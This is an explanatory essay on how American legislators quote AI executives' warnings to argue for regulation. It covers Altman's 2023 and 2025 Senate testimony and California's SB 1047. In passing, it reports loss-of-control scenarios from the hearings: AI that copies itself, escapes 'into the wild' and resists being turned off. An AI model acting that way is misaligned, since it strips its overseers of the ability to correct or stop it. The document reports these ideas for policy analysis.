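# How American legislators quote AI executives' warnings to argue for regulation

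## What politicians quote, and why a maker's own warning carries weight

Since 2023, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that their technology could wipe out jobs, escape human control or kill everyone. American legislators who want to regulate the industry quote these executive warnings, meaning public statements by the head or a founder of an AI company that AI may cause serious harm. On February 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont quoted several to the Senate, inviting his colleagues to hear from the industry's leaders "in their own words" (Congressional Record, 2026). He began with Elon Musk's prediction that "AI and robots will replace all jobs", then cited Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who expects AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

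Shortly before, Sanders had told the same chamber that Musk and other billionaires were putting money into AI to become richer and more powerful. He plainly distrusted their motives, but he asked senators to take the forecasts seriously, while allowing that the speakers might be exaggerating or might have some details wrong. There is a respectable argument for believing a warning from someone whose motives you distrust, odd as that looks.

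### The speakers and their statements

Five executives matter most. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He told senators that the company "studies, builds, and deploys" AI, in testimony reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and was running the start-up Inflection AI in 2023, before he moved to Microsoft. Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, helped to found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. All five compete with one another to build the technology they warn about.

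AI executives' warnings of extinction or loss of control are their gravest statements and also their vaguest. Around the time of a meeting with senators in September 2023, Musk said, "There's some chance—above zero—that AI will kill us all" (Fortune, 2023). Nobody can check such a claim against events until it is too late to matter. Forecasts of job loss are easier to check because they often include a date and a class of worker.

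Legislators also quote executives who ask for regulation, because the request looks like the industry's consent to a law. And they quote companies' promises to stop training or releasing a model under certain conditions. Companies publish these promises voluntarily, and no law enforces them. A legislator can try to turn such a promise into a legal duty, or can point out that the company has broken it.

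The best-known extinction warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released in May 2023. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed as heads of their companies, as did Suleyman, then at Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which makes image-generating models. Musk is not among the prominent signers, but two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed. One member of Congress, Representative Ted Lieu of California, also signed.

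The Center for AI Safety kept the text to one sentence to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts who worried about them see how many others did. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for an effort on the scale of the one that reduced the risk of nuclear war. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so a politician who cites the list can be confident about who signed. But the sentence contains no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no proposed law, so someone can quote it as easily to support a research budget as to support a ban.

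### Why the listener believes it

A statement against interest is one that appears to hurt the speaker's own position, and courts have long treated such statements as more credible. Judges normally exclude hearsay, a report of what someone said outside the courtroom, because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker, but they make an exception when the words damaged the speaker. According to UNC School of Government's *Statement Against Interest*, a guide to North Carolina's version of the rule, the official reason is that people do not say things that damage themselves unless they have good reason to believe they are true.

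An AI executive's warning carries weight because it seems to go against his financial interests. He earns money when people buy AI and when governments leave it alone, and telling the public that AI may kill them should drive away customers and invite regulation. He would not take those risks for a claim he thought false, so he probably believes it. He also sees unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders do not, so his belief is some evidence that the danger is real. Such a warning is good evidence that he is sincere, but people often overlook that a sincere person can still be wrong about the future.

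A warning is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an executive, because warnings are bad for business, would issue one half the time if the danger were real but only 5 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing the executive's warning multiplies the senator's odds by ten (50 divided by 5), to 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. If the same warning came from a campaigner who would issue it 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 80 percent of the time if it were not, the senator's estimate would rise only to about 22 percent.

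Political scientists have worked out this logic for advisers. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) builds on a 1985 model by Randall Calvert in which a leader learns most from a biased adviser who recommends the unexpected. For example, a president learns more from a hawk who advises against a war than from a neutral analyst who gives the same advice.

Newspaper endorsements offer a test with real voters. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, compared readers' voting intentions before and after newspapers endorsed a presidential candidate, and found that endorsements moved readers less when they matched the paper's known leaning. According to Brown University's (2011) summary of the results, the New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 won over less than 1 percent of its readers. The largest effects came from surprising endorsements by the Chicago Sun-Times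 and the Denver Post.

Politicians, too, are more persuasive when they speak against their own party's interest. In *What Works*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky describes two experiments from 2010 on the false rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would set up "death panels" to ration treatment. A correction from a Republican, whose party gained from the rumour, worked on both Republicans and Democrats. Corrections from a Democrat or from medical and retirees' groups did less, and their effect disappeared within a week. Even the Republican's correction left no lasting shift in opinion overall, though the people who had read it remained more likely to reject the rumour.

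The most general account comes from Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, who asked when an uninformed person should believe a stranger. In their model, set out in *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004), a listener must choose between two options and a speaker tells her which is better. The speaker may lie, and the listener is unsure whether he shares her interests or knows anything. Lupia and McCubbins prove that, with no other factors involved, she can rationally follow his advice only if she thinks it more likely than not that their interests agree and there is some chance that he knows the answer.

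A senator like Sanders sees an AI executive as knowledgeable but doubts that they share interests. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a listener with such doubts can still believe a speaker if someone may check his claim, if he faces a penalty for lying, or if she can see that he gives something up by speaking. Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory, where volunteers earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, with help from an adviser who might profit from their success or from their failure. In some rounds the experimenters added a fine for lying or a chance that the truth would come out. The theory predicts that volunteers in those rounds should follow the advice only when the fine or the chance is large enough. An executive's warning relies instead on the speaker visibly giving something up. Sanders can believe Musk's warning without thinking Musk is on the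 workers' side, as long as he thinks Musk had no reason to give it unless he meant it.

### Where the inference weakens

That last condition often fails. Suleyman's forecast alarms accountants, but Microsoft sells software to their employers, who have reason to buy a machine that does most office work. The forecast appeals to investors for much the same reason. Because a job-loss warning also describes the product's market, it is a weak example of a statement against interest. In the invented example above, suppose the prospect of publicity and investment leads an executive to issue a warning 40 percent of the time even when there is no danger. The senator's estimate then rises only from 20 percent to 24 percent. A warning of extinction is harder to use as marketing, though it too implies that the speaker's machines are extraordinarily powerful.

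The other weakness is that a warning may invite rules that the speaker can afford. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for the expensive testing a licence requires, but the expense might put a start-up out of business. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that govern them to benefit themselves and hurt their rivals. When technology leaders met senators in September 2023, they agreed that AI needed regulation, but Fortune observed that their recommendations largely followed their companies' interests. For example, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had just released a model free of charge, praised open-source AI. Executives' support for regulation can also change. By May 2025, Altman and three other technology executives were urging the Senate to take a hands-off approach, Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*.

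In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a case about a confession that also implicated someone else, the Supreme Court held that the part of a statement that damages the speaker does not make the rest more credible. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," the Court wrote. By the same reasoning, an executive who says that AI could kill everyone, and that Congress should therefore license its developers, may deserve extra credibility for the warning but not for the proposal.

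Critics go further and say the whole warning is a performance for gain (the theatre objection). Some evidence suggests otherwise. *AI CEOs are scaring America* (Axios, March 2026) cited a poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, and reported that several chief executives had privately told Axios they feared a movement to ban AI. So the warnings do seem to harm the industry. But that harm is shared by every AI company and mostly comes later, while the executive who gives the warning gets attention the same day. He could accept that trade without believing much of what he said. The evidence fits a mixture of sincerity and self-interest, in proportions that probably differ from one speaker to another.

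### Where the quotations appear

A quotation almost never has legal force, wherever a legislator uses it. But at a hearing, a member of Congress can read an executive's words back to him and ask whether he stands by them, as Senator Richard Blumenthal did with Altman in May 2023. The executive's answer is more credible than a statement in an interview. A review of *The Democratic Dilemma* explains why with the example of jurors, who believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers cross-examine them and prosecutors can charge them with perjury. Lying to Congress is also a crime. The threat of prosecution works best for statements of fact, such as what a company's tests found, because prosecutors can do little about a forecast that turns out wrong.

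A floor speech goes into the Congressional Record but doesn't change the law, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in one, including misquotations. Press releases and newsletters have even less official standing, and campaign material is aimed at voters who will seldom look up the original quotation. In campaigns, AI companies may be paying for the argument as well as supplying the quotations. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the two firms fighting each other through a single Manhattan congressional race.

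A quotation comes closest to law when it appears in a bill's findings, the opening part in which Congress states the facts that justify the measure. If the bill passes, the findings become part of the statute, and a judge may consult them to work out what Congress was trying to do, but they impose no duties on anyone. Their main use comes earlier, in persuading other members. Legislators face hundreds or thousands of bills, and Lupia argues that on most of them, most legislators rely on shortcuts instead of studying the details. A warning from an executive whose company builds the technology is a convenient shortcut.

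### Three tests for a quotation

The first test is whether the quotation is accurate. This can be hard to settle because much of what circulates is paraphrase or hearsay. In *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, Edgerton (2023) reported Musk's warning about risks to civilization from the account of an unnamed person inside a closed meeting. In a newsletter post, *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned "how AI could destroy humanity within a decade". He was paraphrasing, so a reader has to check the two men's statements to find out whether they gave that timeframe.

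The second test is whether the quotation keeps its conditions. Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 about concerns that a sufficiently powerful AI, "without appropriate safeguards", could threaten humanity as a whole. He placed this danger at the extreme end of a spectrum of problems. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the passage. Without the three words about safeguards, he would seem to be condemning AI as such. In a subtler case, Sanders told the Senate that OpenAI's mission is to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses those words to define artificial general intelligence, and states the mission as ensuring that such systems benefit all of humanity. One may well doubt that OpenAI will manage this, but a listener who heard only Sanders would not know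 that the company had claimed it as its mission.

The third test is whether the quotation supports the measure proposed. In September 2026 Sanders unveiled a bill that would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Suleyman's forecast about office work, even when quoted accurately, supports retraining or unemployment insurance but gives very little support to such a ban. A warning about loss of control supports it better. Even then, an executive who thinks a technology dangerous may want a licence to build it, so a senator who quotes him in favour of a ban has to supply the rest of the argument himself.

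## Sam Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

Senator Blumenthal's questioning of Altman on May 16, 2023 is the clearest case of a legislator reading an executive's warning back to him and asking what he meant. Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. ChatGPT was less than six months old, and several senators said they did not want to repeat Congress's failure to act in time on social media. Altman testified under oath beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longtime critic of the AI industry's methods.

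### How a warning about extinction became a question about jobs

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing an AI-generated statement in his own voice. ChatGPT had written the text, and software trained on his floor speeches had cloned the voice. Before questioning the witnesses, he listed the harms that worried him and said that perhaps the biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution, with "the displacement of millions of workers".

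The whole exchange is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal told Altman that he had once called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said that effect was his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was and whether he shared the concern.

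Altman answered only the part about jobs, without mentioning the survival of humanity or naming his biggest nightmare. He expected a significant effect on employment but thought it very difficult to predict. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at doing tasks rather than whole jobs. He expected it to automate some jobs entirely and create others that he believed would be much better. He finished by saying he was optimistic about the jobs of the future.

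After Montgomery had talked about retraining and Marcus had given his own view of the labour market, Marcus said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", he said, and the committee ought to find out. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. This time Altman said his worst fear was that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he went on. He still did not say how, and Blumenthal thanked him and moved on. Harm to the world could mean mass fraud or mass unemployment as easily as extinction.

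The line Blumenthal read out comes from Altman's 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and is plainly about extinction. Altman's next sentence compares superhuman machines with an engineered virus, which he thought more certain to arrive but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe". He imagined a machine that pursued its goal without hating people, needed resources they were using, and wiped them out much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Surviving the development of such a machine, he wrote, "may not be possible". He thought it was probably still some way off but would not say whether that meant ten years or a hundred. Neither this post nor its sequel mentions employment.

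Blumenthal quoted Altman accurately but misinterpreted him, though he offered his interpretation as a guess and invited a correction. He may have wanted to turn a claim that sounded like science fiction into something his voters would recognise. The interpretation mattered because it changed which remedy made sense. If superhuman machines might kill everyone, the obvious remedy is to control who builds them and what the builders must prove first, whereas the remedy for job losses is the skill training and relocation that Blumenthal had mentioned in his opening statement. The guess also gave Altman an easier question. Had Blumenthal simply asked whether he still believed the sentence, Altman would have had to stand by it or retract it under oath. Instead, he could answer a question about jobs with the kind of optimism that any technology company would be happy to publicise.

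Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked a more literal question and got specific proposals. He told the witnesses to assume that "a berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman's suggestions included testing whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", which would be a form of the loss of control he had written about in 2015. The rest of the panel paid little attention to the subject. Near the end, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, listed the harms he had noted: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" but moved on to another topic before anyone could reply.

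The blog post's date affects how much weight it deserves. In 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups, and had not yet co-founded OpenAI. One reader who commented on a repost, *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, trusted the posts because Altman wrote them before he had a financial or reputational stake in building such machines. The theatre objection is weak here, since he had no AI model to advertise and no rival laboratory to burden with rules. But he also lacked the inside knowledge that makes an executive's warning worth hearing. By reading the line to Altman when he was head of OpenAI, Blumenthal gave it an insider's authority that it lacked when Altman wrote it.

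There is some evidence that Altman still meant it in 2023. Late in the hearing, he said the senators had spent most of their time on current risks, which he thought appropriate, and asked them to discuss more capable systems as well. Blumenthal replied that they had talked privately and that he knew Altman cared. Marcus said Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent from the next chair in a way that television did not convey. This is only one man's impression, and a skilled performer would try to create it, but Marcus was a hostile witness with no reason to flatter Altman.

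### What Altman asked for

Altman had long wanted regulation. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, the sequel to the 2015 post, he called on the American and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, and said this would require a new agency. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they might have to work on computers cut off from any network and get human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement. He doubted that such safeguards would stop anything except accidents. He especially thanked Dario Amodei for reading drafts.

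His 2023 proposal was milder but had the same core. He suggested to the subcommittee that the government combine licensing and testing for models above a threshold of capability. When Kennedy pressed him, he described three parts. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. It would also write safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release. Independent experts would then audit models against those standards.

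Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which models should need a licence. Altman said the easiest way to decide was by the computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as methods became more efficient. He preferred to define dangerous abilities, and gave two offhand examples: changing what a person believes or does, and helping to create new biological agents. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that anyone could license such a vast technology. Altman told her that the licence was meant for future models, as companies moved towards AI that matches people in general ability, and that existing models did not need it.

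### How senators received a company asking for rules

Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic. He could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He was also the first to quote Altman's new warning, repeating to him that things could go "quite wrong". He said the witnesses had described the dangers in terms that were hard to forget. He used the warning to ask whether the government had the speed and expertise to respond, which he doubted.

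Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the most enthusiastic questioner. He compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a licence from a commission. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too, and whether an agency should be able to revoke it and put a company out of business. Altman said yes to both. Graham then asked Montgomery the same questions, and she did not agree. IBM wanted what she called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself, and she told Graham she did not think a new agency was needed. The two companies wanted quite different laws, though Durbin had just praised them for making the same request. IBM's version would have left OpenAI's most powerful models unlicensed as long as nobody put them to a high-risk use.

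Hawley was more skeptical of relying on an agency. He said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them, and he asked why Congress shouldn't let people sue instead. "Can't people sue us?" Altman replied. Hawley answered that no federal law guaranteed it. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow, since a case can take a decade, but he did not want to rule them out.

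The witnesses also raised the risk of regulatory capture. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the perils of an agency, Altman said that rules might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else moved ahead, and that they might impose a burden that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Marcus added that a captured agency could appear to regulate while only keeping out the little players. To Altman's credit, he raised the problem and wanted lighter rules for start-ups and open-source developers. But he also told Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that having few companies at the leading edge had benefits as well as dangers, because the government would have fewer of them to watch. A licence that applied only to the leaders would not protect OpenAI from small firms today, but it could make it harder for one of them to become a leader later.

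Hawley asked the panel about an open letter that he said called for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him on the spot, saying it asked only for a pause on systems more advanced than GPT-4. Altman rejected even that, preferring audits and safety standards to "a calendar-clock pause", but he said he expected OpenAI to find things it did not understand and to need a pause at some point.

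Blumenthal ended by saying that he had heard many industries say they were in favour of rules, "but not those rules", and that they usually turned out to dislike every rule. He said he sensed something more genuine this time. He also warned that the companies would "run circles" around a new agency if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

### The July hearing and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

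The subcommittee met again on July 25, 2023, to discuss principles for regulation. By then, the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction, and Blumenthal's language had changed. In the transcript that Hendrix (2023) published at Tech Policy Press, the senator talks about an out-of-control device that copies itself and resists being turned off, and about an "existential threat". He still called job losses potentially one of the worst nightmares, but he no longer interpreted talk of extinction as being about them.

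The witnesses were Amodei, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei's warning was much more specific than Altman's. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon need knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that this scarcity helps keep people safe. Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools at the time could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, they could fill in all of them within two to three years.

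This kind of executive warning is the most useful to a legislator because it describes a mechanism, rests on a test that others could repeat, and has a date. It also fits the law that Amodei proposed, which would require new models to pass safety tests before release, some of them run by outsiders and by the government's own security experts. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency did the job, but he insisted that the science of testing was in its infancy and needed funding, because without good measurement the whole system would be "a rubber stamp".

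The warnings became stronger as people repeated them. Bengio reminded the senators of Altman's warning that if this technology goes wrong, "it could go terribly wrong", but Altman had said "quite", not "terribly". Later Blumenthal told the panel, "I think all of you agree, we're not decades away" from superhuman AI, and put it at perhaps a couple of years, but the witnesses did not agree. Bengio answered that it might take a few years but could also take a couple of decades. Amodei's estimate of two to three years referred to biological weapons, and he put truly autonomous systems further off, though perhaps not by much. Blumenthal also conflated two dangers. Amodei had warned about people using AI to make a weapon, but Blumenthal described an AI that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own" and told the witnesses that they had described such things in their testimony.

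None of this made the case for safety testing wrong, and Bengio and Russell supported regulation at least as strongly as Amodei did. Bengio estimated that good rules could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, but did not show how he got that figure. Russell wanted the government to pull from the market any system that broke certain rules, so that companies would have a financial reason to understand what they were selling.

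In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a short outline for a law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report serious incidents. Blumenthal had already listed most of these proposals in July as the emerging consensus, and the licence closely resembles the one Altman had asked for in May.

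The framework also included liability rules that Altman had not asked for. They would let people sue AI companies for harm and make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. At the May hearing, Hawley had proposed letting people sue, and in July Blumenthal had defended the idea as a check on agencies that fall under an industry's control. The two senators thus accepted the executives' warnings and half of what they proposed, but added a safeguard against the executives themselves. The framework was only an outline, and Congress never turned it into law.

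### What senators absorbed from the witnesses

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) bears on whether senators generally adopt what such witnesses tell them. Leach studied the May and July hearings and four more that the same subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, covering 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony in all. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. She also wrote memos on the beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators appeared to share.

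She found three beliefs. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. The second is that its development is inevitable, so trying to stop it is pointless; Booker, for instance, said in May that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies building AI are advancing American values against China's. In her view, all three suit the industry because they make strict rules look futile or unpatriotic.

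Leach also reports that senators often dropped the qualifications from industry witnesses' claims. Altman said in May that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not. In July Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example. This evidence concerns AI's benefits, and it supports the finding less well than it appears to. Two sentences later, Blumenthal called the uses "potentially productive", but Leach's quotation ends before that. Her other example is Durbin's remark about the enormous potential of AI, but he too said "potential", and he made the remark in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken that day.

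Senators also seem to drop qualifications when they repeat warnings about AI's dangers, which Leach did not examine. Blumenthal's "couple of years" for superhuman AI is a clearer example than either of hers, because the expert he was summarising corrected him minutes later. If senators do this with both promises and dangers, the most likely cause is that politicians prefer short, definite statements, and there is no need to assume that the industry planted them.

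Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts 10 of 16 in her text, but her list has 21 names. She labels eight of them as purely industry representatives. The number reaches 13 only if it includes everyone with a partial or former industry tie, including Marcus and Bengio, who had come to warn the senators about the industry.

Leach's reading of the transcripts can show that a way of talking exists and how it works in an argument, and anyone can look up the passages and disagree. It cannot show how common the pattern is, because Leach gives no counts of how often each belief appeared or how often a senator challenged it. No second person coded the same testimony, so readers cannot tell whether someone else would have found the same three themes. Showing that the witnesses caused the senators' beliefs would also require some evidence of what the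 senators thought beforehand. Leach argues, for example, that belief in inevitability kept Blumenthal and Altman from even considering rules that would slow development or limit the companies' power. But both men had supported a licence that an agency could revoke, and losing it would slow a company's development or limit its power.

### May 2025: the same witness for the other side

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. According to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

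Altman, who had called for a licensing agency in 2023, told the Senate in 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", the word people remembered from the hearing. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* compared the two positions, and Lima-Strong called the change a notable shift in posture.

Cruz used the testimony immediately. The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Fox Business's *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* quoted the senator as saying that all four, though they came from "different parts of the AI universe", had agreed it would be disastrous to adopt "that heavy-handed regulatory approach". He contrasted their agreement with what he saw as the Democrats' preference for European-style rules.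 The catastrophe he warned of was a Chinese victory brought about by regulation. That same month, House Republicans proposed the moratorium on state laws.

Like Blumenthal and Durbin two years earlier, Cruz quoted people who build AI as expert support for a policy he already favoured. But his quotation is weaker evidence than theirs, because a company that objects to a licence is speaking for its own interest. The agreement among the four adds less than Cruz implied, because a chip maker, a cloud provider and two AI developers all make money when AI grows quickly.

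In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the industry needs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to support the development of standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." In 2023 he had told Kennedy that an agency should write and enforce safety standards. A senator who wanted federal standards could have quoted three of Cruz's four witnesses in support.

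Democrats could also quote Altman's own company. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman began by assuring the committee that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked him about OpenAI's plans to reorganise and whether it would honour the promises in its charter, according to *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025), published by her office that day.

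### Why Altman changed his position

The most generous explanation is that Altman was talking about two different proposals. In 2023 he wanted to require a licence only for models above a high threshold and to spare start-ups and researchers. In 2025 Cruz described a heavy-handed European approach, and a person can consistently want the first and fear the second. This explains only part of the change, because Altman had also told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before anyone could deploy it. If an agency grants a licence based on those tests, the government is approving the model before its release.

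The government had changed too. In 2023 the Democrats controlled the Senate, and both parties' leaders on the subcommittee wanted to be seen to act. In 2025 Donald Trump was president, and Cruz had called the hearing because he wanted to remove rules. The main guess in Mowshowitz's post is that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes", which were very different from those of two years before. Both testimonies are consistent with an executive telling each audience roughly what it hoped to hear.

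OpenAI's needs had also changed. In 2023 its famous product frightened people, and asking for oversight was a good way to win trust. By 2025 the company needed electricity, data centers and capital. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reported that Altman called investment in infrastructure critical, and that all four executives wanted simpler policy for AI projects and fundraising. A company with those needs wants the goodwill of the party in power and has little to gain from proposing a regulator that the party does not want.

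Altman's changing response to the objection that regulation would slow the United States down and let someone else build superhuman AI first helps in judging between these explanations. In 2015 he dismissed it, arguing that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome America's "huge head start". In 2023 he told Welch that this was a real danger, but that a well-designed agency could manage it. In 2025 it was the theme of both the hearing and his testimony. His concern about falling behind grew along with his stake in the race, which suggests self-interest. But China's AI industry was also much stronger in 2025 than in 2015, so someone with no stake might also have become more concerned.

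The new government and the company's new needs probably explain most of the change, as well as its timing. Both came at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered more. The difference between the two proposals mainly made the change easier to defend.

Senators who had treated Altman's request for licensing as the industry's consent to a law lost that argument when he changed his mind, and their opponents could then cite him instead. Legislators can rely more on the sentence Blumenthal read out in 2023. It is a claim about what superhuman machines might do to people, and OpenAI's change of position on licensing doesn't make that claim any more or less likely to be true.

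## State bills that turned company promises into law in California, New York and Illinois

Congress never enacted the licence Altman asked for in 2023, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The laws' sponsors relied less on executives' warnings than on the companies' voluntary safety commitments. A warning is evidence that there may be a problem, but a promise also shows what the company thinks it can do about the problem, so the company can hardly call a law requiring the same thing unworkable.

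Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, made this argument most often. He began with an outline called SB 294, which would have made AI laboratories "practice responsible scaling", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Anthropic calls its own safety policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 294 would have required laboratories to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found.

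### SB 1047 and the promise to test

Wiener's full bill, SB 1047, followed in February 2024 and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill would require developers to limit any significant risks found in testing, keep a written safety plan, and be able to shut a model down completely.

*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement from Scott Wiener's office, mentioned warnings from unnamed "business leaders" and noted that several California developers had made voluntary commitments on cybersecurity and safety testing. It quoted scientists, retired defence officials and start-up founders, but nobody who ran a company large enough for the bill to cover.

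By August the companies' promises had become Senator Scott Wiener's main argument for the bill. He told KQED that it required only the safety testing that laboratories had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". CalMatters (2024) wrote that he wanted to codify tests that companies had already agreed to with President Biden and other world leaders. When the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, his office quoted him as saying that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

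The companies had already promised to test their models, but SB 1047 went beyond testing. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, forced developers to hire outside auditors, and fined them up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model that did serious damage. Wiener never showed that the companies had volunteered for any of these measures, and most objections were to legal risk and enforcement, not testing.

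Musk was unusual among the executives who had warned about AI in supporting the bill. CalMatters reported that he and Bengio both argued, in part, that AI could do significant harm and that the federal government had not done enough to address it. Musk's support is more impressive than a general call for regulation, because his company xAI would have faced the same duties once it trained a large enough model. But the bill would also have burdened OpenAI, a competitor he was suing.

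### Three letters in two days

On August 21, 2024, about a week before the final votes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He supported the aim of developing powerful models safely, but argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks (OpenAI, 2024). He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

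Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office, he said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and took this as a sign that OpenAI found the bill's core duties reasonable. That was slightly unfair, since Kwon had objected to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board. But Kwon had not named any safety duty that OpenAI would be unable to carry out. Wiener concluded that the bill asked large laboratories "to do what they've already committed to doing".

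Kwon listed OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House among the federal efforts he preferred to a state law, while Wiener cited the same commitments as proof that the state law was reasonable.

Amodei also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that day. The legislature had adopted many of the amendments Anthropic had requested and rejected many others. He wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He warned that serious misuse of AI was possible in as little as one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. He still worried about how the state would handle audits and about the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had occurred.

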